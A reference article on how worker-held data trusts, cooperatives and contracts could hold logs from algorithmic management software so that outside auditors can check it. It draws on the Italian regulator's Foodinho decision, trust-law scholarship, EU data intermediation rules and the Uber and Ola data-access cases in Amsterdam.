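# Worker-held data cooperatives and trusts as a way to audit software that manages workers

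## Software that manages workers, and who holds its records

Algorithmic management is the use of software, including artificial intelligence (AI), to assign, monitor, evaluate, pay or discipline workers. Examples include a delivery app that picks the courier for each order and a program that draws up a hospital's rota. Such software produces logs, time-stamped records of what it received, decided or did. The logs normally stay with the company that built the software or the company that runs it, so a worker who disputes a score or a suspension has to argue over evidence that the other side holds. One proposed remedy is to place copies of the logs with a trust or cooperative that is accountable to the workers and can give outside auditors access on agreed terms.

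"AI management system" here means software that manages people. The international standard ISO/IEC 42001 uses the same phrase for the policies and procedures by which an organisation governs its own AI.

### What the software does

Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu (2025), in *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, define algorithmic management as the use of software to fully or partially automate tasks that human managers used to do. The software can be simple, and much of it does not use AI.

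Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024), a decision by the Italian data protection authority, describes one system in unusual detail. The authority's inspectors examined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the food delivery company Glovo, in 2022 and 2023. Foodinho's software assigned each order using five inputs: the courier's vehicle, the courier's position, the distance to the pick-up point, the distance from there to the customer, and the charge left in the courier's phone. A score determined which couriers booked shifts first. The software also affected pay, since Foodinho could withdraw a shift's guaranteed payment when a courier passed orders on to someone else.

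In 2022 Foodinho's system recorded 6,369 deactivated accounts and 53,861 blocked ones in Italy. An account could be blocked because of an expired document or too much undeposited cash, and the first notice went out automatically. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports the Dutch regulator's finding that software at Uber deactivated drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud or after poor customer reviews. Uber has appealed and, in Euronext's *Dutch regulator fines Uber*, denies ever having automated a permanent deactivation.

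### One decision, from input to outcome

A courier in Florence might book a Saturday dinner shift with Foodinho and not turn up, without cancelling or checking in. Couriers could cancel without penalty until a minute before the start, and could check in from 25 minutes before the start until 10 minutes after it.

Foodinho's "excellence score" combined four parameters over the courier's last 28 days of using the platform, with recent days counting for more. In Florence the weights were:

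score = 0.45 × orders delivered + 0.05 × no-shows + 0.33 × customer ratings + 0.17 × work in high-demand shifts

Each parameter was scored from 0 to 5. The no-show parameter had a weight of 5%, so even a fall from 5 to 0 would take only a quarter of a point off the total. But missing a Saturday dinner shift also lowers two other parameters, because demand is usually high then and the absent courier makes no deliveries.

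The software also rescaled every parameter against the whole fleet of the city. If the lowest raw value in Florence was 4 and the highest was 5, it stretched that range to run from 0 to 5:

rescaled value = 5 × (raw value − lowest in city) / (highest in city − lowest in city)

A courier with a raw 4.2 would end up with 1, and a colleague with 4.8 would end up with 4. It then rescaled the total in the same way. This has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to check the sum: a courier with a perfect copy of their own records still could not reproduce their own score, because the calculation depends on other people's. (Foodinho told the regulator in 2024 that it intended to drop the rescaling.)

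New shifts became bookable on Mondays and Thursdays at 16:00, and couriers with higher scores had priority. The inspectors found many fully booked shifts, including some every day in Rome and Milan. So the Florence courier opens the calendar, finds next Saturday full, and loses an evening's income. A complete trace of that outcome would need roughly these entries:

| Event | Log entries |
|---|---|
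| Courier books the shift | Courier's code, shift, time of booking |
| Courier misses check-in | Start time, check-in window, absence of a check-in or cancellation |
| Software updates the parameters | New raw values, lowest and highest values in the city |
| Software computes the score | Rescaled values, city weights, weighting by date, total, version of the formula |
| Calendar opens | Time at which this courier could book, places left in each shift |
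| Courier tries to book | Shift requested, result, places left at that moment |

The inspectors saw a database table of excellence scores, and Foodinho supplied the percentage of each shift that had been filled. The other entries are inferred from how the system worked, and a company might not keep all of them.

An entry also does not always record the true reason for an event. The investigation began after a courier died in a road accident while making a delivery and Foodinho disabled his account. Staff had to choose a reason from a fixed menu that had no option for death, so the reason in the log was "other".

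### How common such software is

The best recent figures come from an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries. In the United States, 90% of managers said their firms had at least one tool for instructing, monitoring or evaluating workers. The average for France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and for Japan it was 40%. More than three-quarters of the US managers reported ten or more of the fifteen uses on the survey's list.

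The OECD notes that these numbers are large partly because the definition is broad. It includes tools that collect data about workers without processing it, so a digital time clock probably qualifies. A firm counts as an adopter if it uses even one such tool, however few of its staff the tool affects.

Surveys of workers give lower figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Digital monitoring, algorithmic management and the platformisation of work in the EU* (2025) reports that software allocates the schedules of 24% of EU workers and the tasks of 21%. In Eurofound's *A new world of work*, 10% of workers said that a computer program determined, to a large or some extent, when they had to work, and 16% said the same of their tasks. Differences in wording may explain part of the gap. Together, the two surveys suggest that software sets the hours of between a tenth and a quarter of EU workers, most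 of whom have never worked for a delivery app.

The uses most likely to end in a dispute are rarer. Across the OECD's six countries, 14% of managers reported tools that sanction poor performance, compared with 23% for tools that reward good performance. In app-based work, software takes over most of the manager's job. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, according to *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026). Most of the evidence on auditing also comes from app-based work, particularly ride-hailing and delivery. Whether it applies to a warehouse or an office has to be judged case by case.

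### Developer, deployer and worker

The developer is the company that builds the management software, and the deployer is the employer or platform that uses it on workers. A ride-hailing platform is often both, but an ordinary employer usually buys or rents its software from a vendor, a developer that supplies other companies.

Glovo's corporate structure gives some idea of what happens to the records when one company runs the software and another uses it to manage workers. A Spanish company, GlovoApp23, owned and ran the platform, and Foodinho used it on couriers in Italy. The couriers' location data sat on an Amazon server in Ireland, under codes instead of names. Although the two companies belonged to the same group, when inspectors asked Foodinho about a field called "rating" in the couriers' app, it first replied that it did not know what the field meant. It also declined to say how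 many people could view couriers' data across borders, partly because, it said, GlovoApp23 alone managed the platform.

A warehouse that rents scheduling software from an unrelated vendor could have at least as much trouble, though this is an inference from delivery work. If the vendor hosts the software, the raw inputs, intermediate scores and version history of the formula are on the vendor's servers or those of a cloud company it pays. The employer has a dashboard, whatever exports its contract allows, and its own payroll and disciplinary files. If the employer runs the software on its own machines, it probably holds the logs but may not know the formula. The worker has payslips, messages and screenshots. A worker who asks only the employer for records may receive an accurate copy of the outcome but nothing about how the software reached it.

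### Audits, and who supplies the evidence

In an internal audit, staff of the developer or deployer examine their own system. Nearly 90% of managers in the OECD survey said their firms had at least one measure for governing these tools, but these measures ranged from written guidelines, which were the most common, to regular software audits.

An external audit is carried out by people who work for neither company. It is commissioned if the company hires the auditors and gives them access, and uninvited if outsiders work without the company's agreement and find their evidence elsewhere. A regulator's inspection is also uninvited, but inspectors can order staff to open the databases.

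Even an honest auditor commissioned by a company depends on that company for evidence. The company chooses which tables and dates the auditor sees, and often the question the audit addresses. If rows are missing, the auditor may have no way to tell. The company also decides how long to keep records. Foodinho at first kept maps of couriers' routes for ten months, then extended the period to as much as ten years. Under the ten-month limit, there would have been no map to settle a dispute over a route from a year earlier.

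Foodinho's own expert report shows the milder version of the problem, in which nobody falsifies anything. The company submitted the report to prove that humans meaningfully supervised the excellence score. Garante Privacy found that the expert had studied manual changes to scores and shifts, but not how the software initially assigned scores. The expert found 198 changes in all of Italy over seven days. Foodinho had counted 36,545 couriers who delivered at least one order during 2022, and the regulator judged 198 changes far too few to count as supervising a workforce that size.

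The inspectors got more useful evidence by extracting records themselves. Foodinho had told them that its outside call centres only signed couriers up and helped them in real time, but a file from the inspection contained numerous deactivations by call-centre operators. The company had also maintained that couriers booked shifts freely, but its own table of fully booked shifts contradicted this. The company had held the complete record all along, and the inspectors needed legal powers to obtain it.

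Researchers without inspectors' powers studied Glovo's app from the outside. They reported what Privacy International's *Research finds Glovo uses hidden scoring system to evaluate couriers* describes as an apparent hidden score, and found that couriers' locations were shared with third parties. EDRi's *Italian DPA’s €5M fine against Glovo marks milestone for workers’ rights* credits the Italian investigation with confirming the researchers' technical discovery. The evidence about the score was less clear. Inspectors found that the app's servers returned a value of 4.5 for the "rating" field, which is probably what the researchers had seen. Foodinho said every courier received the same 4.5 by default, a leftover from an older version of the app. Outsiders can establish that a field exists, but it is much harder for them to establish whether it affects anyone's work.

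The same limit applies to workers' own experience. Wang (2026) points out in *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* that an empty calendar could result from falling demand, customers' preferences, a change in the worker's profile or an intervention by the platform. To tell these causes apart, a reviewer needs to know what work was available at the time, how the algorithm chose among workers and whether the worker's eligibility had changed, and few workers can see this information.

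### The custodian and the six steps

A custodian is a body other than the developer or deployer that holds copies of logs and decides who may use them. It could be a university or a public agency, but under this proposal it would be a body that answers to the workers.

In a data trust, trustees manage data, or rights over data, for beneficiaries. The trustees owe the beneficiaries fiduciary duties, which are legal duties to act with undivided loyalty to them. Here the beneficiaries would be the workers whom the records describe, and they would not have to run the trust themselves.

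A data cooperative is an organisation that its members own and govern and that manages data about them for their benefit. One example is the Driver's Seat Cooperative, which helped drivers and researchers investigate gig platforms.

Data cooperatives and trusts are both narrower than "worker data collectives", a term that Hsieh, Rao and colleagues (2024) use in *Worker Data Collectives as a means to Improve Accountability* to cover wikis, social media groups and tracking apps as well. They list collectively auditing data that platforms withhold as one purpose of these collectives. They leave open how to govern and sustain them, and how to protect workers' privacy while outsiders use the pooled data.

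An audit can help the courier in Florence only if six things happen in order. A failure at an early step affects the later ones. For example, if the export omits cancelled bookings, even a loyal trustee and a competent statistician will reach the wrong answer.

1. **Obtain.** Someone gets the booking, score and shift records out of Foodinho or GlovoApp23, or captures them from couriers' phones.
2. **Check.** The custodian tests whether the records are complete and whether anyone has altered them.
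3. **Hold.** The custodian keeps them secure, under rules that the company cannot rewrite and that the couriers can enforce.
4. **Release.** An auditor receives enough to answer the question, without a map of where each courier lives.
5. **Analyse.** The auditor works out whether the missed shift lowered the score as the formula prescribes, and whether the low score or plain demand closed off the following Saturday. Because of the rescaling, this takes data on many couriers.
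6. **Act.** A union, court, regulator or the company itself uses the finding to correct the score, compensate the courier or change the system.

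## Legal forms of the custodian and what each predicts

A custodian's legal form determines who controls the records, whose interests those people must serve, and what a courier can do if the people in control serve someone else's interests instead. The main options are a trust, a cooperative and a set of contracts.

### How a trust works

A trust gives control of an asset to a trustee and the benefit of it to a beneficiary. Whoever puts the asset into the trust is called the settlor.

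A trust for Foodinho's couriers would begin with a deed that names the trustees and sets out their powers. Each courier would then put into the trust copies of records they already have, a right to obtain more from the company, or both. Within the terms of the deed, the trustees would decide what to request from Glovo, which auditor could see it and for how long. The couriers would be both settlors and beneficiaries, but they could not give the trustees daily instructions unless the deed allowed it.

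In *Bottom-up data Trusts*, Delacroix and Lawrence (2019) contrast the trustees' duty of loyalty with the ordinary duty of care, which requires only reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. Under the duty of loyalty, trustees may draw a fee for their work, but they may not otherwise profit from the trust or let their own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If trustees sold couriers' route data to an insurer, with good security, and kept the money, they might have met the duty of care but would have broken the duty of loyalty.

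A courier who suspected such a sale could sue the trustees, who would then have to prove that they had acted loyally, prudently, transparently and impartially. That helps the courier, because the courier can see no more of the trustees' dealings than of Glovo's. A court can order trustees to account for what they did, make good a loss or step down.

Trustees could find it difficult to be impartial. Because Foodinho's scores were relative, a correction that moved one courier up the ranking would move another down. Trustees who asked for such a correction would be helping some beneficiaries at the expense of others, and the trust deed would need a rule for these cases.

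The loyalty rule also excludes the cheapest arrangement, in which the company keeps the logs and promises to act as the workers' fiduciary. The American legal scholar Jack Balkin has made a similar proposal, that online companies become "information fiduciaries" with limited duties. Delacroix and Lawrence object that a company cannot be loyal to the people described in its data while it owes its shareholders the profit from that data. They want independent trustees and an express trust, one that people set up deliberately.

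### Pooled rights and a choice of trusts

Delacroix and Lawrence wrote about anyone whose data is collected by companies. Their examples are patients, social media users, relatives who share genes, borrowers and shoppers, so applying their theory to workers extends it.

They start from the weakness of individual rights. EU data protection law lets people demand copies of their data, move some of it elsewhere and sometimes have it erased, but few do. They cite a 2018 study by Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten in which some large organisations had never received an access request and others released data only after a second request.

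Under their proposal, members would pool these rights, and trustees would exercise them for everyone. A company would negotiate its terms with the trustees, so users would only need to tell it which trust they belonged to instead of reading and accepting the terms themselves. The trustees could also negotiate consent collectively and offer researchers what Delacroix and Lawrence call "pre-authorized" access. An auditor could then apply once to the trustees of 5,000 couriers instead of approaching each courier.

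The trustees don't have to store the data themselves. One trust could run the servers, another could only set the policy, and a third could leave its members' data where it already is. The last option would be of little use for an audit, because the company could still delete or edit the only copy.

People would choose among many trusts with different priorities, such as medical research, income or privacy, and could switch when their views changed. For this to work, Delacroix and Lawrence argue, new trusts must be easy to create, the data must be secure, and members must be able to move their data and have it erased. Because the data can be erased, trustees can threaten to withdraw it from a company that misuses it.

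The threat of requesting erasure would not work well for workers. A platform needs location and payment records to run deliveries and pay for them, so it will often have lawful grounds to refuse. If it did agree, it would destroy the evidence needed for an audit. A workers' trust would have to rely instead on requests for copies, complaints, publicity or a union's bargaining power.

Delacroix and Lawrence's closest example to a courier's score is the credit score. People who need a loan can hardly refuse to let a credit agency hold their data, and the rights to erase or move it mostly do not apply. Delacroix and Lawrence suggest that trustees could still use members' information rights to make the agencies explain themselves. This role is more modest than renegotiating the terms of data use, but it is nearly the same as an audit.

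They also describe several unsolved problems. The people who understand data best are the most likely to join, so trusts would strengthen those who need it least. Enrolling everyone in a default trust, as some countries do with pensions, could remedy this, but Delacroix and Lawrence are wary of the paternalism. Some records also describe several people at once, which makes it unclear what a departing member may take away.

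### The property objection

The best-known objection is that data is "not capable of constituting property in the legal trust sense", so trustees would have nothing to hold. It comes from the Open Data Institute's *Data trusts* (2019), a legal report by Queen Mary University of London and the law firms BPE Solicitors and Pinsent Masons. The report drew on three pilot projects, on wildlife crime, food waste and city services. According to Out-Law, Pinsent Masons' own news service, the institute called UK trust law "inappropriate" for data trusts and recommended more work on corporate structures.

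English case law gives the objection some support. In a 2014 dispute over a subscriber database, Lord Justice Floyd said that the law has never treated information itself as property, only the physical medium that carries it and the rights it creates.

Delacroix and Lawrence reply that trustees would hold the rights over the data, so the status of the data itself does not matter. McFarlane (2019), in *Data Trusts and Defining Property*, explains the point with a solicitor's client account. The solicitor has a right to payment by the bank, rather than ownership of particular banknotes, and holds that right on trust for the clients. English courts have long accepted that people can hold such a right on trust, even though it is not property for some legal purposes. For example, a third party who interferes with it is not automatically liable, unlike someone who takes a car.

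This reply is persuasive as an account of English law. It is also relevant to what the trustees would have to acquire, for which there are at least three possibilities.

The simplest right to hold on trust is a contractual one. If Glovo agreed to give a custodian access to its database, the custodian could, in McFarlane's view, hold that right on trust for couriers. The difficulty is commercial, since Glovo would have to agree or a law would have to compel it.

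Rights under data protection law are harder to put in a trust. McFarlane thinks trustees could hold them if individuals can assign them, but calls this "a big 'if'". Delacroix and Lawrence concede that people cannot currently transfer the rights of access, portability and erasure to a third party. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, lets a non-profit body bring complaints and court cases on people's behalf, but that provision does not mention these three rights. Delacroix and Lawrence conclude that legislation is needed, and add that a custodian based on contracts would face the same obstacle.

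English law allows a trust over a right that its holder cannot transfer. The leading case concerned contracts held by the boxing promoter Frank Warren. But the original holder becomes the trustee, so if each courier held their own access right on trust, there would be thousands of small trusts and no pool. A courier can also authorise someone to send a request for them, but the right stays with the courier, who can withdraw the authority.

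The third possibility is to put copies of the records under the trust, together with the disks that store them and any rights of confidence in them. This gives trustees something to look after once the records arrive, but does not help them get the records.

A trust's validity can also depend on how it is drafted. McFarlane notes that in English law, a trust that exists only to advance a purpose is valid only if the purpose is charitable. Auditing Glovo's software might not qualify. A trust for the benefit of named couriers, with a power to let auditors in, should avoid the problem. Founders could also set up the trust under the law of a place that allows private purpose trusts, such as the Cayman Islands.

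Marinotti argues in *Data Types, Data Doubts & Data Trusts* that American trust law does not allow one general trust over everything called "data", which includes personal information, digital files, trade secrets and AI-generated content. If legislatures would have to act first, data trusts lose the advantage of being ready to use and must compete with other schemes that also need new laws.

The last point applies in Europe too, since Delacroix and Lawrence themselves ask for legislation. Their reply also depends on people having rights that a trust can hold. The Data Trusts Initiative, which supported pilot trusts, likewise concluded from a workshop in January 2021 that data trusts require individual rights that trustees can hold, and that those rights differ between countries. Where workers have no statutory right to their records, a trust can pool only what they collect themselves or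 obtain by agreement.

Later work has moved towards the rights-based view. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021) defines a data trust as one in which people delegate data rights, or the benefit of those rights, to trustees. Its working group included Delacroix and Lawrence but also staff of the Open Data Institute and Pinsent Masons. The report still described data trusts as untested, whereas data cooperatives already existed.

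Mills & Reeve's *Structure of a data trust* raises the further objection that trustees must act in the best interests of the beneficiaries. This duty is awkward when a data trust has to balance the interests of data suppliers and data users, as in a typical business partnership. But it is the main reason to choose a trust when workers are setting up a custodian to counter their employer's monopoly on evidence.

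### The cooperative and the contract

Members of a cooperative normally have one vote each, however much data or money they contribute. They elect directors, who run the cooperative from day to day. A courier who disagrees with a decision to release records can speak against it at a meeting, stand for the board or help vote the directors out.

The directors' legal duties usually run to the cooperative as a whole. A single member may therefore have no claim against directors who sacrificed that member's interests for the good of the rest. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that those in charge may have to advance the interests of all members at once, or reach a consensus before they act. If 600 full-time couriers and 400 students belong to the same cooperative, the full-timers can choose to audit the allocation of weekday shifts every year and never examine weekends, and the students would have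 to persuade the others or leave.

A contract between the company, the custodian and the auditor can set out who supplies which logs, who may read them, for what purpose and for how long, without requiring members or trustees. Houser and Bagby (2023) explore data trusts built entirely from "bundles of contracts", with an independent fiduciary between technology companies and the people the data describes. The fiduciary's loyalty would come from the agreed terms, so it would not depend on whether data is property.

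A contract mainly binds those who sign it, so if Glovo and a custodian agreed to delete the logs early, couriers who were not parties might have no way to object. It may also provide little protection if an auditor passes the records to somebody else. Porcaro's *In trust, data* (2021) bases its case for trusts partly on these situations: a trust can keep its assets separate when the organisation managing them fails, and its remedies can let beneficiaries reclaim unauthorised products made from their data. But Porcaro also criticises the use of "data trust" as a catch-all term for community data protection schemes.

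The forms can be combined. Delacroix and Lawrence allow for a trust whose trustees must continually consult the members, which would work much like a cooperative but with stricter duties. A cooperative still needs contracts with its auditors and its cloud provider.

### Loyalty, exit, liability and availability

| | Trust | Cooperative | Contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Trustees owe it to the beneficiaries | Directors usually owe it to the cooperative | Whatever the parties agree |
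| Exit | On the terms of the deed | By resignation, under the cooperative's rules | By notice or expiry, for the parties |
| Liability | Trustees answer personally for breaches | The cooperative answers; members usually risk only their stake | The party in breach answers, up to any agreed cap |
| Outside common-law countries | Uneven | Widely available | Widely available |

Exit is harder for workers than the table suggests. A shopper who dislikes one data trust can join another, but Florence may have only one body with enough couriers' records to reconstruct a score. Moving to a rival with thirty members would achieve little. Members who leave during an audit can also spoil the result for those who stay, by removing records that the auditor needs for comparison. A custodian could let members withdraw from future audits while keeping records already in use, though data protection law may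 limit this.

A trust legally imposes the strictest liability, but Delacroix and Lawrence acknowledge that this offers little protection if a trustee who loses thousands of location histories cannot afford to compensate anyone. They ask whether trustees should carry insurance and who should pay for it. Strict liability could also make trustees cautious about admitting auditors, since a leak would expose them to claims and refusing access probably would not.

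The trust is an English invention, and legal systems based on civil codes have traditionally been reluctant to adopt it. Italy's civil code does not count data as a "good", because data is intangible. However, Italy is a party to the Hague Trusts Convention, under which countries recognise trusts governed by foreign law. Couriers in Florence might therefore set up a trust under English law, at extra legal cost. Delacroix and Lawrence add that civil law has its own roles that carry many of a trustee's duties. For most workers in continental Europe, a cooperative is likely to be easier to set up than a trust.

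### Data cooperatives in EU law

The EU's Data Governance Act of 2022 recognises data cooperatives by name. Their members can be individuals, one-person businesses or small and medium-sized firms, so self-employed couriers can belong. Their main aims are to help members exercise their data rights, to discuss which uses of data would best serve members, and to negotiate terms before members consent.

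The Act treats their work as a "data intermediation service", which connects people who have data with people who want to use it. A provider must notify a national authority before it starts. It must keep the service legally separate from its other business and may not use the data for its own purposes. When it helps individuals exercise their rights, it must act in their best interests.

The Act also affirms that GDPR rights are personal and that people cannot waive them. A cooperative in the EU can therefore negotiate one set of terms, but each member still has to give or refuse consent, which would mean thousands of individual decisions.

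The Act applies to services that aim to create commercial relationships, so it may not cover a small workers' custodian that lends records to university auditors for free.

The EU now plans to repeal the Act and move a lighter version of its rules into the Data Act, a 2023 law on access to data. The plan is part of the "digital omnibus", a package of amendments that the European Commission sent to the member states in November 2025. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), a compromise text of 29 May, justifies the plan by describing compulsory regulation as an unnecessary cost in an emerging market, and the present rules as too strict for providers to find a financially sustainable business model.

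In that version, registration would become voluntary. A registered provider could call itself "recognised in the Union" and use a common logo. It would still have to act in individuals' best interests and keep a log of its intermediation. Larger providers would only have to keep their other services functionally separate, for example in a different department, and small ones would be exempt even from that. The exemption could help a courier cooperative that wanted its own analysts. A provider that broke the rules and did not correct the breach would lose the label and its place on the register. Data cooperatives have no separate category in the registration rules and would apply for the same label as any other intermediary.

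The digital rights network EDRi criticises this change in *The Digital Omnibus reopens the EU data acquis*, arguing that mandatory registration was supposed to create a meaningful label backed by enforceable obligations. The main risk for workers is probably that an unregistered, employer-friendly body could imitate a registered one and offer to look after their records. Workers would have to notice the missing logo to tell the difference.

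The change is not yet law, so the 2022 Act still applies. The Council, which represents the member states, announced its negotiating position on 21 October 2026 in *Digital rulebook* (2026). It will next negotiate with the European Parliament, White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*. The May wording may not survive, because a June draft from two parliamentary committees contained its own new rules on data intermediation, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026).

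### The case for collective control of workers' data

The Data Governance Act and Delacroix and Lawrence both start with an individual who has data and needs help managing it, while Calacci and Stein (2023), in *From access to understanding*, start with the workplace. They argue that regulating the collection and use of data at work is now more a matter of regulating working conditions than of data protection, and that existing data protection law fails workers for this reason. They also examine how workers already combine data protection law, labour law and technology to obtain and use the data they produce, and where the rules fall short.

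A Foodinho courier, for example, could not check their score alone, or opt out of being scored and keep the same access to shifts. The formula that scores couriers in a city resembles a pay scale or a rota, which workers usually contest together.

Treating data as a working condition strengthens the case for pooling it but doesn't settle who should hold the pool. A works council or a union could claim the role on the same grounds, and either might have a power to bargain that a new trust lacks. Workers also have a reason to make decisions about the data together, but they still need a procedure for doing so because they may disagree about what they want from it.

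### Five predictions

The five predictions below are this reference's own, since none of these works presents its claims as a list of tests. They are drawn from the theory so that each can be tested against evidence.

1. Leverage: a custodian that exercises many workers' rights together will obtain more than the same workers would by asking separately. "More" could mean extra fields, faster replies, fewer refusals or better terms. The prediction fails if a company sends a thousand coordinated applicants the same incomplete file that it sends to one.

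2. Independence: records held outside the company will support findings that the company cannot shape. This requires more than a separate server. If the company produced the only copy and chose what to put in it, the custodian may be storing the company's version of events. Loyalty to workers can also make a custodian's evidence less convincing to a court or an employer, so independence from the company is different from neutrality.

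3. Pre-authorised access: an auditor will start work sooner when one body has already negotiated the terms. The relevant measure is the time from application to usable data, compared with recruiting workers one by one. Slow committees, cautious trustees or a legal need for fresh individual consent could use up the time saved.

4. Loyalty: the people in charge will put members' interests ahead of those of funders, customers, partner organisations and themselves. If the legal form matters, trustees should do better at this than directors, and directors better than managers bound only by contract. The informative cases are those in which loyalty is expensive, such as a lucrative offer for the data or an audit result that embarrasses a union ally.

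5. Exit: custodians whose members can leave easily, and take their records with them, will serve those members better. For this to work, members have to be able to see how the custodian behaves and have somewhere else to go. Exit may also undermine leverage, because every member who leaves takes away some of the rights and records that gave the custodian its bargaining power. A custodian that loses few members may be serving them well, or may simply be the only one in town.

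## How records reach the custodian

A new custodian starts with no records to audit, whatever its legal form. Workers can request their own files under data protection law and pass them on to the custodian. Newer laws require some platforms to hand over more, and workers can also collect records on their phones without the company's help.

### What a worker can request

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, anyone can make a subject access request, which is a demand for a copy of the personal data an organisation holds on them. For a courier, this includes locations, customers' ratings and any score the company has calculated. The company normally has one month to reply, and may take two more if the request is complex.

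Article 20 adds a right to data portability, which lets people receive certain data in a machine-readable form and pass it to someone else. The company must send the data directly to the recipient if that is technically feasible. The right covers only data that the person "provided", which European regulators read to include data the company observed, such as locations, but not conclusions it drew. A Foodinho courier can therefore transfer route data but probably not the excellence score.

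*Confronting algorithmic management using subject access requests* (Perrig, 2023) shows what a reply can contain. Perrig told ten food couriers in western Switzerland that they could ask for their data. Six asked, and four received their data and agreed to share it. Perrig used these replies and interviews with managers to reconstruct the two files that a typical platform keeps. One is a profile with the courier's customer rating, number of trips and average trip time. The other is a log of every change of status, such as "En route" or "Idle", with the time and coordinates. Perrig could not access the algorithm that used this data to assign orders.

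Such files could confirm that the courier in Florence made no deliveries on the Saturday evening, but they would not show which shifts were still free when the courier next tried to book.

A reply may also cover only a short period. Brave New Europe's *Gig Economy Project* followed Guillaume, who drove for Uber in Geneva from 2017 to 2022. He received two months of location data and two days of records showing when he was connected to the app. Uber told him that releasing more location data could put other people at risk, and that he should name a more specific period. The files were so hard to use that he needed five other people, including an engineer and a mathematician, to analyse them.

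### Worker Info Exchange against Uber and Ola

The longest attempt to fill a workers' data trust by requesting records began in Britain. According to Responsible Data's *Data rights for workers in the gig economy* (2019), four Uber drivers spent almost a year asking for their GPS records and total logged-in time so they could work out their hourly pay, with little success. They sued in March 2019. One of them, James Farrar, also founded Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that would file requests for drivers and pool the replies.

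In July 2020 the App Drivers & Couriers Union (ADCU), which Farrar had co-founded, took Uber to court in Amsterdam. The Uber company that controls drivers' data is based there, according to TaxiPoint. The drivers asked the court to order Uber to respect their right to send data straight to the union's new trust. *Taxi drivers want to know what Uber's algorithms know* (Meyer, 2020) reports that Farrar accused Uber of having "deliberately blocked" drivers' access to stop the trust. Uber said its privacy team worked hard to provide any data that individuals were entitled to.

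The district court ruled in March 2021 on three cases, two against Uber and one against Ola, another ride-hailing company. Both companies had argued that the drivers were abusing their rights by seeking data for collective bargaining and a data trust. The court disagreed. Computer Weekly's *Uber and Ola ordered to hand over more data to drivers* quotes its reasoning that people who ask for their data do not have to state a purpose, and that wanting evidence for a lawsuit is not an abuse. Tech Monitor adds that the court confirmed that the union could make requests on drivers' behalf. Without these two findings, a custodian in the Netherlands could hardly have used access requests.

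The drivers obtained much less data than they had asked for. The court ordered Uber to give them anonymised ratings for each trip, where it had previously given only an average over the last 500, and to give two drivers accused of fraud the data behind the accusation. It ordered Ola to release anonymised ratings and the data it used for drivers' earnings profiles and "fraud probability scores". But the court rejected most of the requests as not specific enough, and it let Uber protect passengers by blurring where trips started and ended. Worker Info Exchange objected that this kept drivers from checking how Uber had calculated a fare.

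The drivers also wanted to know how the software reached its decisions. The GDPR grants "meaningful information about the logic involved" for decisions under Article 22, which must be fully automated and have a legal or similarly significant effect. Gellert, van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021), in *The Ola & Uber judgments*, explain how the court applied this test:

- Ola's software deducted money from drivers for trips it judged invalid. The court found the effect significant and told Ola to disclose the main criteria and their role in the decision.
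- Uber's software matched drivers with passengers. The court held that the drivers had not adequately shown a significant effect.
- Uber deactivated drivers after its software flagged possible fraud. Uber said that a team of staff made the final decision, and the drivers did not contest this, so under Dutch procedure the court treated it as proven.

The result on deactivations is therefore weak evidence about how Uber dismissed drivers. It mainly shows how hard the test is for people outside the company, who must argue about how automated the system is before they can see how it works.

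In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal went much further, recognising a right to information about the logic of matching, fraud detection and dynamic pricing, according to IViR's *Platform worker rights after the Amsterdam Court’s Uber & Ola rulings*. In dynamic pricing, an algorithm sets each fare and each payment to the driver separately. WageIndicator's *April 2023* reports that Uber had one month to comply or face a penalty, and that a PDF did not count as machine-readable. Two years earlier, the lower court had let Ola keep its existing format, according to Eurofound (2021).

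Uber had still not fully complied 32 months after the union's complaint. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that in October 2023 a court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in a case about two dismissed drivers, plus €4,000 for each further day of non-compliance. The daily penalty was roughly a ten-thousandth of Uber's average daily revenue in 2019, which was about $38 million, or around $14 billion for the year.

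### Acting under a worker's mandate

Before Worker Info Exchange requests a driver's data from Uber, the driver signs a mandate authorizing it to act on their behalf. Uber then sends the data to the driver, who decides whether to share it. ADCU describes the same procedure on the sign-up page for one large joint request to Uber. The custodian may therefore never receive a record, either because the company withholds it or because the driver doesn't forward it.

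Companies can also challenge a representative's mandate. In a submission to the European Data Protection Board, Worker Info Exchange complained that platforms refused reasonable ways of proving a worker's authorisation, and that Uber contacted workers directly after receiving a request on their behalf, which it considered intimidating. Many platforms accepted requests only through the worker's own app, which shut representatives out. Platforms have a legitimate reason to check identities, since a forged mandate would give a stranger someone's location history. That could justify requiring a phone call or a signed form, but it hardly justifies accepting requests only through the app.

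Worker Info Exchange argued that such conduct breaches Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets people mandate a non-profit to complain or sue for them. The argument is open to doubt because that right does not extend to access requests. Article 80(2) allows countries to let such bodies complain or sue without a mandate. The UK chose not to adopt this option, so Worker Info Exchange could not complain on behalf of all Uber drivers there and had to sign them up individually. Adopting it would have made the law easier to enforce, but would not have entitled the custodian to a copy of every driver's records.

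### Whether numbers gave the drivers leverage

The theory of data trusts predicts that workers who exercise their rights together will obtain more than they would separately. The Amsterdam cases support this only in part. The four drivers who asked for their data in 2018 and 2019 got little. Drivers backed by a union, a non-profit and a specialist lawyer later won ratings for each trip, data used in their fraud scores and explanations of the software.

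The groups in court were small. WageIndicator's *March 2021* counts three drivers in the Ola case. The gains came from court orders, and a single driver with the same lawyer might have won them too. Size alone also seems to have done little to make Uber cooperate, though the evidence comes from the union's campaign material. On the crowdfunding page for its court case, the union said it had helped hundreds of drivers make requests and that Uber "refuses to accept any collective approach". On the sign-up page for its joint request, it said Uber delayed individual requests and answered them incompletely. The organisation's main contribution was probably its ability to keep a lawsuit going for years.

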